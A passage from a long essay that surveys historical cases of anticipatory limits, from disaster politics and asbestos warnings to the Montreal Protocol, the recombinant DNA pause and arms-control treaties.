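
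Sharing the burden equally does not seem to have been essential. Cape Town's 50-litre limit was nominally equal but harder on large families, and Japan's rules openly favoured the powerful. Tree planting spread there once people could expect to keep the timber or leave it to their heirs. Cod fishers had no such assurance, because others could catch any fish they left.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the three cases differ in almost every other way. Cape Town needed households to change their habits for some months, Newfoundland needed an industry to shrink, and Japan needed investments that took fifty years to pay off. Krznaric warns against drawing many specific lessons from a few historical cases.

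All three cases are also famous for how they ended. Krznaric picked Japan as an example of a society that overcame scarcity. Other societies may have had similar bans, clearer use rights and the same concern for their descendants, but still lost their forests and left few records. Studying only the survivors is as misleading here as it is with congestion charges. Luck also affects which cases count as successes. If the rains had failed again in 2018, Cape Town might have reached Day Zero despite the same sacrifices, and historians would now say its residents acted too late. A fairer test would start with every city that faced a severe drought, or every fish stock that scientists warned about, and compare cases where limits were adopted early with cases where they were not.

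## Whether disasters and early warnings lead to limits

Canada closed its cod fishery only after most of the fish had gone. Many people conclude from cases like this that societies accept limits only after a catastrophe. If so, severe harm should regularly lead to limits, and warnings without harm should rarely do so. Political scientists have tested the first prediction by studying floods, fires and storms, which strike some places and spare similar ones nearby. Evidence on the second comes mainly from histories of hazards such as asbestos, which harmed people slowly and out of public view.

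### Disasters as focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such disasters "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and which the public and officials learn of at the same time.

Between disasters, a small group of officials, companies and experts may control both how a government defines a problem and who gets to discuss it. Baumgartner and Jones called this a policy monopoly and used the idea to explain why some policies hardly change for many years, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). A disaster can weaken the monopoly because outsiders can point to the damage and demand a say.

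Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law seventeen months later. It made shipping companies liable for more of the damage and required new tankers to have double hulls.

Cases like this suggest that a disaster can achieve what years of argument could not. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found a more limited effect. Most focusing events change which issues dominate debate, which does not necessarily lead to a law, and interest groups then try to widen the debate or contain it. Birkland (2018) warns that the idea that events speed up new policies is appealing but needs careful examination, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that events have different effects in different policy areas.

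### Votes for relief but not for preparation

Disasters change how much American governments spend, but mostly on repairing harm. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The spending covered relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops and grants to families, and preparedness, such as flood defences, emergency planning and training for firefighters. The study controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings to test whether a president's party gained votes where it had spent more.

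Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was a very good investment. A 1% increase in spending, about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage in the next election cycle by an estimated $49 million, or a little over $7 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep working after that, and Healy and Malhotra put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for wear and interest. The first-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, but even the lowest figure is more than the dollar spent.

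Spending moved in the opposite direction. These are the amounts per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars and without grants to fire departments, most of which were a response to terrorism:

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

By these estimates, spending an extra dollar per person on preparedness before the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and saved the country about $4 billion more than that. It would have won the president's party no votes, while spending the same money on relief would have won about 11,000. A politician who spends on preparedness instead of relief therefore forgoes votes, although the study provides no clear evidence that voters punish preparation.

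Voters' short memories do not seem to explain this. They rewarded relief from earlier in a president's term about as much as relief in the final year, and they ignored preparedness projects even when a president had started and finished them within one term. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for clearing debris or repairing public property. Since 99.6% of preparedness spending also went to collective projects, the study can't show whether voters dislike spending before a disaster or simply prefer direct payments to collective projects. Either explanation is discouraging for anticipatory limits, which pay individuals nothing and also take something away. But the study is only indirect evidence about limits, because it measured spending.

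Later research disputes that voters don't care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, and argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. The two studies could both be right, because people may want protection such as a levee without noticing who provided it. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the communities may have differed in other ways.

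The same data suggest that harm does not reliably lead to prevention. Counties that suffered more damage got more government relief afterwards, but not significantly more preparedness spending.

### Floods, fires and climate votes

Switzerland is a more direct test, because its citizens vote on single issues several times a year. In *Do natural disasters help the environment?*, Baccini and Leemann (2020) examined eight national votes between 1998 and 2009 on measures connected to climate change. They compared municipalities that had suffered a damaging flood or landslide in the year before the vote with unaffected ones with similar terrain, rainfall, party loyalties and flood risk.

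The pro-climate side won an average of 42.2% of the vote, and a recent flood added about 2.3 percentage points, or around one point by a second method. Floods that came after a vote were not associated with its result, and floods did not change how people voted on relations with the European Union, so the effect probably wasn't just due to flooded places being more inclined to vote yes. Turnout on climate measures also rose after floods, so some of the effect may come from climate supporters who would otherwise not have voted, rather than from people who changed their minds.

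The effect was larger where more people had degrees, and would have been close to zero in a municipality with no graduates. Baccini and Leemann had no direct measure of whether people in each place knew that emissions can make floods more likely, so they used education as a stand-in. Graduates differ from other voters in many ways, so the pattern may have another explanation, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the main result.

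Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020), in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, found that a recent wildfire in California raised support for costly climate measures by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of it. The effect was almost nil beyond 15 kilometres, and also in Republican areas, where fewer people believed in climate change.

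Swiss and Californian voters also had a specific measure to vote on that addressed a cause of the harm. After Storm Vaia flattened forests in north-eastern Italy in 2018, voters could only choose between parties. Bocconi's *Vaia and the Ballot Box* reports research by Cremaschi and Stanig showing that the storm helped the Lega, a party sceptical about climate change, because voters rewarded its handling of the emergency. Voters in the American counties had likewise rewarded help after a disaster.

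Harm therefore seems to move opinion towards a limit when people already connect the harm to a cause and have a remedy to vote for. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) supports the part about causes. It combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policies. Exposure to five of the seven kinds was not linked to support. Exposure to wildfires was linked to more support and exposure to heavy rain to less, but both links disappeared after adjusting for each country's size and how many of its people believed in climate change.

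This test was unlikely to detect an effect of exposure, because the survey was anonymous and nobody knew which respondents had been through a flood or a fire. If Hazlett and Mildenberger are right that a wildfire's influence ends within 15 kilometres, it would be too local to show up in a national average. People's politics may also partly determine whether they attribute extreme weather to climate change, since someone who already supports a carbon tax has a reason to make that connection.

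Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, matched 1,451 Americans to weather records for their counties. Participants chose between options that differed in the bonus they paid and the real carbon emissions they caused. They had to move a cursor over each figure to see it, so the researchers could track what they looked at. Extreme weather in the previous month did not by itself make people look more at the emissions, but those who blamed climate change for such weather looked at them more and were more likely to give up money to reduce them.

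Cologna and colleagues also found, however, that exposure to floods, droughts and wildfires was more closely linked to support among people who did not strongly blame climate change. Wyss and colleagues found that recent extreme weather was linked to more attention to emissions only among such people. Perhaps those who already made the connection had little room to become more concerned, while some of the others learned something new from a disaster. If so, people do not always need the right explanation before a disaster, but someone still has to offer them one.

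### How long attention lasts

In Switzerland, a flood immediately before a vote raised the pro-climate share of the vote by an estimated 9.4 percentage points. The effect then shrank by about one point a month, and after ten months Baccini and Leemann could no longer distinguish flooded municipalities from the rest. If 45% of a town would normally support a measure, a flood could give the measure a majority there if the vote came within about four months.

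Such a flood helps only measures already on their way to a vote, because collecting the signatures for a Swiss initiative and debating it in parliament take far longer than ten months. The oil spill in Alaska likewise helped a law that Congress had been arguing about for years.

California's flood defences followed the same sequence. In January 2005 experts called the weak levees of the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and in 2006 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Even in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect, 67% voted yes. Supporters cited Katrina in the official argument for the measure. The experts had identified the cause and the remedy before Katrina, but large-scale action began only after people had seen another city flood.

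Attention can also fade before a project is finished. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levee and pump repair among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The first survey let people choose two priorities and the second counted only one, which exaggerates the fall but can hardly explain all of it.

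A law or signed contract is more likely to outlast the mood that produced it than a promise to act later. But politicians may pass whatever is ready, even if it fits the last disaster better than the next. After the September 11 attacks, the United States spent heavily on preventing attacks on passenger jets, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that it may have focused too much on airline security while neglecting natural disasters.

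### A century of warnings about asbestos

Many harms never produce a focusing event. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) collects 14 histories of such harms, including one of asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre used in insulation, cement and brakes. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor told a government committee that lung disease had killed a patient of his, the last survivor of an asbestos workroom.

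British factory officials considered asbestos dust in 1911 and again in 1917, and decided both times that there was too little evidence for further action, although nobody was collecting much. A government survey published in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers and in most of those who had done the job longest. Rules to control the dust followed in 1931, but they covered only factories that made asbestos products, not the many people who later cut and fitted those products, and inspectors rarely prosecuted anyone.

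In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Five years later, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, even in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain tightened its factory rules in 1969, when asbestos was already in homes, schools and ships across the country.

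A television documentary in July 1982 had much of the effect of a focusing event. It followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos factory for nine months as a teenager. An official committee had recommended stricter controls in 1979, so the government already had proposals to act on. In 1983 it introduced licences for contractors who worked with asbestos insulation. It banned blue and brown asbestos in the mid-1980s and white asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

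Asbestos cancers usually appear decades after people breathe in the fibres, so a limit imposed only after workers began dying came too late for those already exposed and could protect only later workers. The agency cites a Dutch estimate of 52,600 asbestos victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030, 34,000 of whom could have been spared if the country had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. In 1965 the link between asbestos and mesothelioma was plausible but not yet proven.

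Asbestos contradicts the simple claim that catastrophes lead to limits. Thousands of deaths did not bring about a ban, because people died one at a time, years after exposure, and often without knowing the cause. Asbestos also gave manufacturers and builders a cheap way to protect people from fire, and good substitutes came late.

### False alarms and hindsight

The agency chose cases in which people now know enough about the damage to judge how governments acted. This makes the histories clear, but it also guarantees that the warnings were right. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings and 20 prove correct. A historian who starts with the 20 disasters will find an ignored warning behind every one, and may conclude that governments should have listened. But a government that had listened to all 100 warnings would also have imposed 80 needless limits.

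Heeding every warning might still have been worthwhile. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are correct and each limit costs 1 unit. If each disaster costs 10, heeding every warning costs 100 and saves 200. If each disaster costs only 3, it saves 60 and is a mistake. The answer depends on how often warnings are false, how much the limits cost and how bad the harm would be. Histories of disasters show only how bad the harm would be.

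The editors looked for false alarms to include in the 2001 volume, but judged that none of the examples suggested to them held up. In the second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched more systematically, examining 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They concluded that most involved real risks, unsettled science or alarms that had never led to regulation. In only four had a government clearly regulated a danger that did not exist or never arrived: an American swine flu epidemic, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease.

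Critics had picked the 88 cases because they seemed persuasive, so it is significant that only four held up as false alarms. But four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false, because warnings that officials rightly ignored usually leave no regulation to examine, and nobody knows how many there were. Hansen and Tickner also had to decide how to classify disputed risks, and a critic could count some of the unsettled cases as false alarms.

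False alarms can hurt people as well as cost money. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysis. Acting on Deane's warning would have required much less. Fans and covers to keep dust out of the workrooms would have cost factory owners little if she had been wrong, and governments could have waited to learn more before imposing a ban, which would have been far more expensive.

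## Legal limits on products, research and weapons

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 in response to a warning that could still have turned out to be false. Chemists had predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet light. The signatories agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. Nearly every country later joined, and worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95%.

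Other limits on new technologies have had less impressive results. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974 but resumed most of them within a year. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, and that ban seems to have held. Five naval powers limited their battleships in 1922, but Japan abandoned the limits in the 1930s. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and secretly built a huge programme to make them. These limits applied to very different groups and asked them to give up different things:

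| Limit | Earlier harm | Whom it restricted | What they gave up | Substitute | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Ozone loss over Antarctica, cause unproven | Makers and users of CFCs | A product with low profits | In development | Trade and production data, air samples |
| Pause on recombinant DNA (1974–75) | None known | Biologists | Some experiments, for months | Other experiments | Colleagues, journals and funders |
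| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Almost none | Armed forces | One new kind of weapon | Ordinary weapons | No inspections |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | A world war and costly arms races | Five navies | Battleships, built and planned | Cruisers and other ships | Ships were hard to hide |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Japanese attacks on China before and during the Second World War | Governments | A whole class of weapons | Nuclear weapons, for some | No inspections |

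### The evidence about ozone in 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift to the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most aerosols. Sunstein thinks people responded so readily because skin cancer was easy to picture and spray cans were easy to give up.

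The scientific case then seemed to weaken. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). But in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling each spring to about 40% below its 1960s level. Satellites had missed this "hole" because their computers rejected readings far below what the models predicted, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005).

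Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses how little anyone had proved when the treaty was signed. Most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no clear ozone loss over the latitudes where most people live, and the available ground-level readings of ultraviolet light had fallen. Benedick has a reason to present the treaty as bold, but the dates support him. An expedition to investigate the hole released its first results about two weeks after the signing, and an international panel did not confirm until March 1988 that CFCs were to blame.

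The ozone hole still had a large political effect. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the frightening image of it drew attention that a gradual decline in ozone could not have. In this respect it worked like one of Birkland's focusing events, although nobody could yet identify anyone it had harmed.

The treaty therefore came before the damage in most of the world, but in Antarctica the damage had already begun. Chlorine there had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect on ozone. Ozone began to collapse once chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion, and by the late 1980s chlorine had reached 3. Countries had crossed a threshold that nobody knew existed. The treaty would have come too late for Antarctica if the loss had been irreversible, but ozone recovers when chlorine falls. Recovery is slow because some CFCs last for more than a century, and one forecast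 Sunstein cites puts full recovery in 2068.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, an American company, had more than half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In the 1970s it campaigned against regulation, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat. In September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol was signed, it announced its support for an international limit. That summer, its scientists had found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested.

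DuPont also had commercial reasons. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the American ban on CFC sprays had left producers with too many factories, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices hadn't risen in more than a decade. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them would take advanced chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would face fewer competitors.

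But customers wouldn't buy substitutes while they could still get CFCs. DuPont had identified several possible replacements by the late 1970s, found them too toxic or too expensive, and stopped funding the research. A limit on everyone would solve the price problem at little cost to consumers. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would raise the refrigerator's price to $518. A manufacturer that switched alone might lose sales to cheaper rivals, but if all of them had to switch, few people would go without a refrigerator to save $18.

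The threat of domestic rules pushed in the same direction. The environmental group NRDC had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, which agreed in a settlement to decide by 1986 whether to regulate CFC production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that this gave the government a reason to want a treaty, since American companies would otherwise face limits their foreign rivals did not. NRDC is describing its own success, but Maxwell and Briscoe also report that industry leaders thought strict American rules were inevitable unless they acted first.

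So in 1987 chemists knew roughly how to make a substitute, but factories could not yet order one. Benedick says the treaty's targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that companies met them sooner and more cheaply than expected because they now knew the CFC market would shrink. Around the time of the signing, DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives, according to Dialogue Earth. A credible limit can thus help create the substitute that makes the limit bearable, provided some companies expect to profit from the change.

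### Costs and benefits, or determined officials

Sunstein argues that the United States backed the Montreal Protocol mainly because it was an excellent bargain. The EPA estimated that complying would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, based on cases of skin cancer and cataracts avoided by 2165. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been worth $1,373 billion. On these figures, cutting was worthwhile whatever other countries did, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

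It still needed the others. These are the losses of ozone that the EPA's analysis predicted:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

American cuts alone would have delayed the damage for some decades, until growing use elsewhere overwhelmed them.

Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Influential studies suggested Kyoto would cost the United States far more than the country would gain, and the Senate opposed it by 95 votes to 0. European governments had resisted limits on CFCs, partly to protect their chemical companies, but supported Kyoto. Both sides switched positions, so the outcomes are hard to explain by one side caring more about the environment.

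Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, rejects this account. He argues that a coalition of scientists and officials, helped by accidents such as the election of Greens to the German parliament, won the treaty despite long resistance from the Reagan administration. The environmental policy scholar Edward Parson, whom Sunstein quotes, also gives most of the credit for the size of the cuts to activist American officials, who took an extreme position and held to it for months against growing opposition.

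The order of events suggests that both explanations are partly right. American officials were already demanding deep cuts when the White House budget office and others tried to weaken their position in 1987. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, and Benedick called it a "major break" in the dispute. Cost-benefit analysis helped the American position survive, though it doesn't seem to have produced it, and it helped only because the estimated costs were so low.

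### Trade, aid and revision

Rich countries' cuts would have achieved little if CFC production had moved elsewhere. The treaty therefore restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Barrett credits this restriction with making membership attractive. Poorer countries also wanted help. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution," and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of its CFCs.

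The negotiators gave developing countries ten extra years before they had to start making cuts. The parties also created a fund, initially of $400 million, which paid essentially all of these countries' costs, including the cost of administering the new rules, according to Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?* The burdens were lighter for countries that had done less to cause the problem. Most British housewives had accepted a similar distinction when small children received extra milk.

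In 1987 the parties did not agree on how serious the danger was, when substitutes would be ready, or even whether 50% was the right cut. Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, explains that the parties to an adaptive treaty deal with this by assuming that nobody can know at the outset what its goal will require, and they change the rules as they learn more. Committees of experts from industry, universities and governments reviewed each use of the chemicals. When asthma inhalers proved hard to replace, for example, the committees allowed more time and consulted doctors and drug companies country by country. The parties also expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

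Starting with an adjustable limit reduces the harm from a false alarm. If the ozone hole had turned out to be natural, the parties could have stopped at a 50% cut or relaxed it. Instead, they agreed in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs completely.

CFCs also leave evidence of cheating in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* reports that many of the clues pointed to China. Researchers could detect the violation from air samples without entering a factory, and emissions later fell. Makers of biological weapons may leave no such trace.

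### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert genes from animal viruses into them. Nobody knew of any harm from such work. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

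The pause lasted about seven months for most of the experiments. A small committee had asked thousands of scientists to accept it, and they seem to have complied although no law required them to. Biologists had little to lose from a short delay and could work on other things in the meantime. Journals, colleagues and public funders could also have punished anyone who ignored it.

Compliance became harder once the potential rewards grew. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded. The next year, while racing other laboratories to isolate the gene for rat insulin, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the agency had not yet approved. Companies were not legally subject to the rules, though most said they would follow them. From 1979 the agency relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the dangers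 were smaller than feared.

Scientists had also made the decision largely among themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted some of the experiments for several months until a panel of residents had reviewed them. The scientists at Asilomar had mostly set aside the possibility that someone would use the techniques to make weapons, as the Soviet Union was starting to do.

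### Blinding lasers and bombs from balloons

By 1995 the United States was developing a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and a Chinese company was offering a portable laser weapon for sale. Both could permanently damage people's eyes at a distance. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against such weapons for years, and in October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons had blinded hardly any soldiers, so this limit was clearly anticipatory.

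Armies gave up very little under the protocol banning blinding lasers. It still allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily, and a soldier who wants to stop an enemy can still use a rifle. The protocol has no inspectors, yet blinding lasers have not been widely used. That may be because the ban works, or only because armies did not much want the weapon.

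An earlier ban on a more useful weapon did not last. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague agreed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". Aircraft could barely carry bombs at the time. By 1907, when governments discussed renewing the ban, flight looked much more promising, and Germany, France and several other powers refused to sign. Italy bombed Libya from aeroplanes in 1911. Governments may find it easiest to agree to ban a new weapon while its value is unclear, but they may reconsider when they find out what it can do.

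### Battleships that rivals could count

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another race to build battleships. In 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The three largest navies scrapped dozens of these ships, some of them unfinished, and the signatories largely stopped building new ones for ten years.

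The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships were fairly easy to count because they took years to build, were hard to hide in a harbour, and governments had to report the size of new ships. Tonnage was harder to check, and Italy and Japan built some cruisers above the agreed limit of 10,000 tons each. The treaty also set no limit on the total number of cruisers until 1930, so navies competed in building those instead.

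The treaty at first saved all three leading countries money, and it protected Japan because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. But many Japanese naval officers resented their country's lower limit and thought it would leave Japan too weak. As these officers gained influence and Japan expanded into China, the Japanese government decided it would do better without the treaty. It gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits ended in 1936. Japan then secretly built the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

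Monitoring had reassured each navy about the others, but it could not make Japan want to stay. Its one lasting advantage was that Japan left openly and the others had two years to prepare.

Nuclear history also shows that countries can agree to unequal limits, but that those left with less need some other reason to accept them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One of these studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but the superpowers agreed on it in 1968, when each could devastate the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

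### Biological weapons that nobody could count

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before a treaty banned them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and germs are slow, hard to control and may endanger the side that uses them. American officials also worried that poorer countries might see them as a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons.

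The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments learned much more about the programme when one of its leading scientists defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

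The convention was easy to cheat on because it provided for no routine inspections, and a country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that knowledge and other intangibles are much harder to control, and that effective systems mostly focus on physical materials.

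Many Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. If so, they faced something like Sen's assurance problem and might have held back if they could have checked. But they may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, and officials who had broken a treaty had good reason to say the other side was cheating.

Verification seems to matter most when a weapon is valuable enough to tempt countries to cheat. Blinding lasers had so little value that the ban has survived without inspectors. Soviet leaders saw enough value in biological weapons to run a vast secret programme, and the treaty gave others no way to stop them. Battleships were valuable and fairly easy to monitor, and countries mostly kept to the limits until Japan chose to leave. This pattern rests on only three treaties and could be a coincidence. Soviet secrecy may also have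 mattered more than the type of weapon, since a newspaper or a member of Congress could have exposed a similar American programme.

### Technologies that people delayed or abandoned

Treaties are only one way people have held back a technology. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects cases in which governments, companies or inventors delayed a technology or gave it up. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a nuclear bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

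Some governments held back because they worried about risks, treaties or their reputation, and others because of cost, political instability or quarrels between departments. Rivalry between officials, for instance, helped to delay India's nuclear weapons. Some delays were accidental. For centuries, people in England did not invest in mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

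The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which the temptation to go ahead with a technology was strong. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three of them, based largely on research by Jeffrey Heninger.

Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Korzekwa estimates that such restrictions have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year, partly because those countries burned more coal instead. Plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 rules and public opposition slowed construction. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely, which made nuclear power still less attractive. The technology therefore became easier to resist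 over time, which is the opposite of Collingridge's entrenchment.

Another is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that. The benefits are very uncertain because nobody has tested it on a large scale. Climate scientists and activists have also blocked small experiments, and opponents can then point to the lack of evidence that it is safe. A norm within a small profession can be strong, but one respected member can weaken it quickly. Few scientists published on solar geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, after which the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

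The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. But the first one for COVID-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Korzekwa notes that regulators get blamed when they approve something harmful but rarely when they block something useful.

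Korzekwa thinks public support for America's nuclear safety rules is gravely mistaken. If that is right, nuclear power shows that a society can restrain a valuable technology for decades, but also that it can keep a limit that does harm.

### Whether the restraint was a real sacrifice

A sceptic can object that most of these technologies offered little advantage or cost too much. Teller's bomb would have been far larger than any military target required, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous. If people didn't need these technologies, giving them up doesn't show that they could give up ones they want. Maas accepts that some of the technologies were, or seemed to be, unworkable, too expensive or redundant.

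He replies that hindsight makes restraint look easier than it was. Many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable. Once a government abandons one, later observers tend to assume that it was never viable, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Unfinished projects also leave few records, so historians probably miss many cases.

The reply offers good evidence that people are bad at predicting which technologies are inevitable. In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer reports that only ten countries have acquired them, although dozens could have, and that one of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its own. But a mistaken prediction doesn't show that anyone made a sacrifice, since people may have expected a technology to spread because they overestimated its usefulness.

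A better test of whether a society gave up something useful is whether similar people adopted the technology and benefited. France built many nuclear plants while neighbouring Italy banned them, so Italy probably gave up something useful. Nuclear weapons also pass this test, since the countries that have them rarely want to give them up. But many countries that went without them, such as West Germany and Japan, had a substitute, because the United States promised to defend them with its own.

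Korzekwa's main doubt is whether developers would have gained much, since a technology can be very valuable to society without giving anyone who could develop it a strong incentive to do so. Suppose a vaccine that arrives a month early is worth $500 billion to the public, but its maker sells the same number of doses at the same price either way. The company then has little reason to push for faster trials. Similarly, much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no power company can sell.

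### Which limits came before the harm

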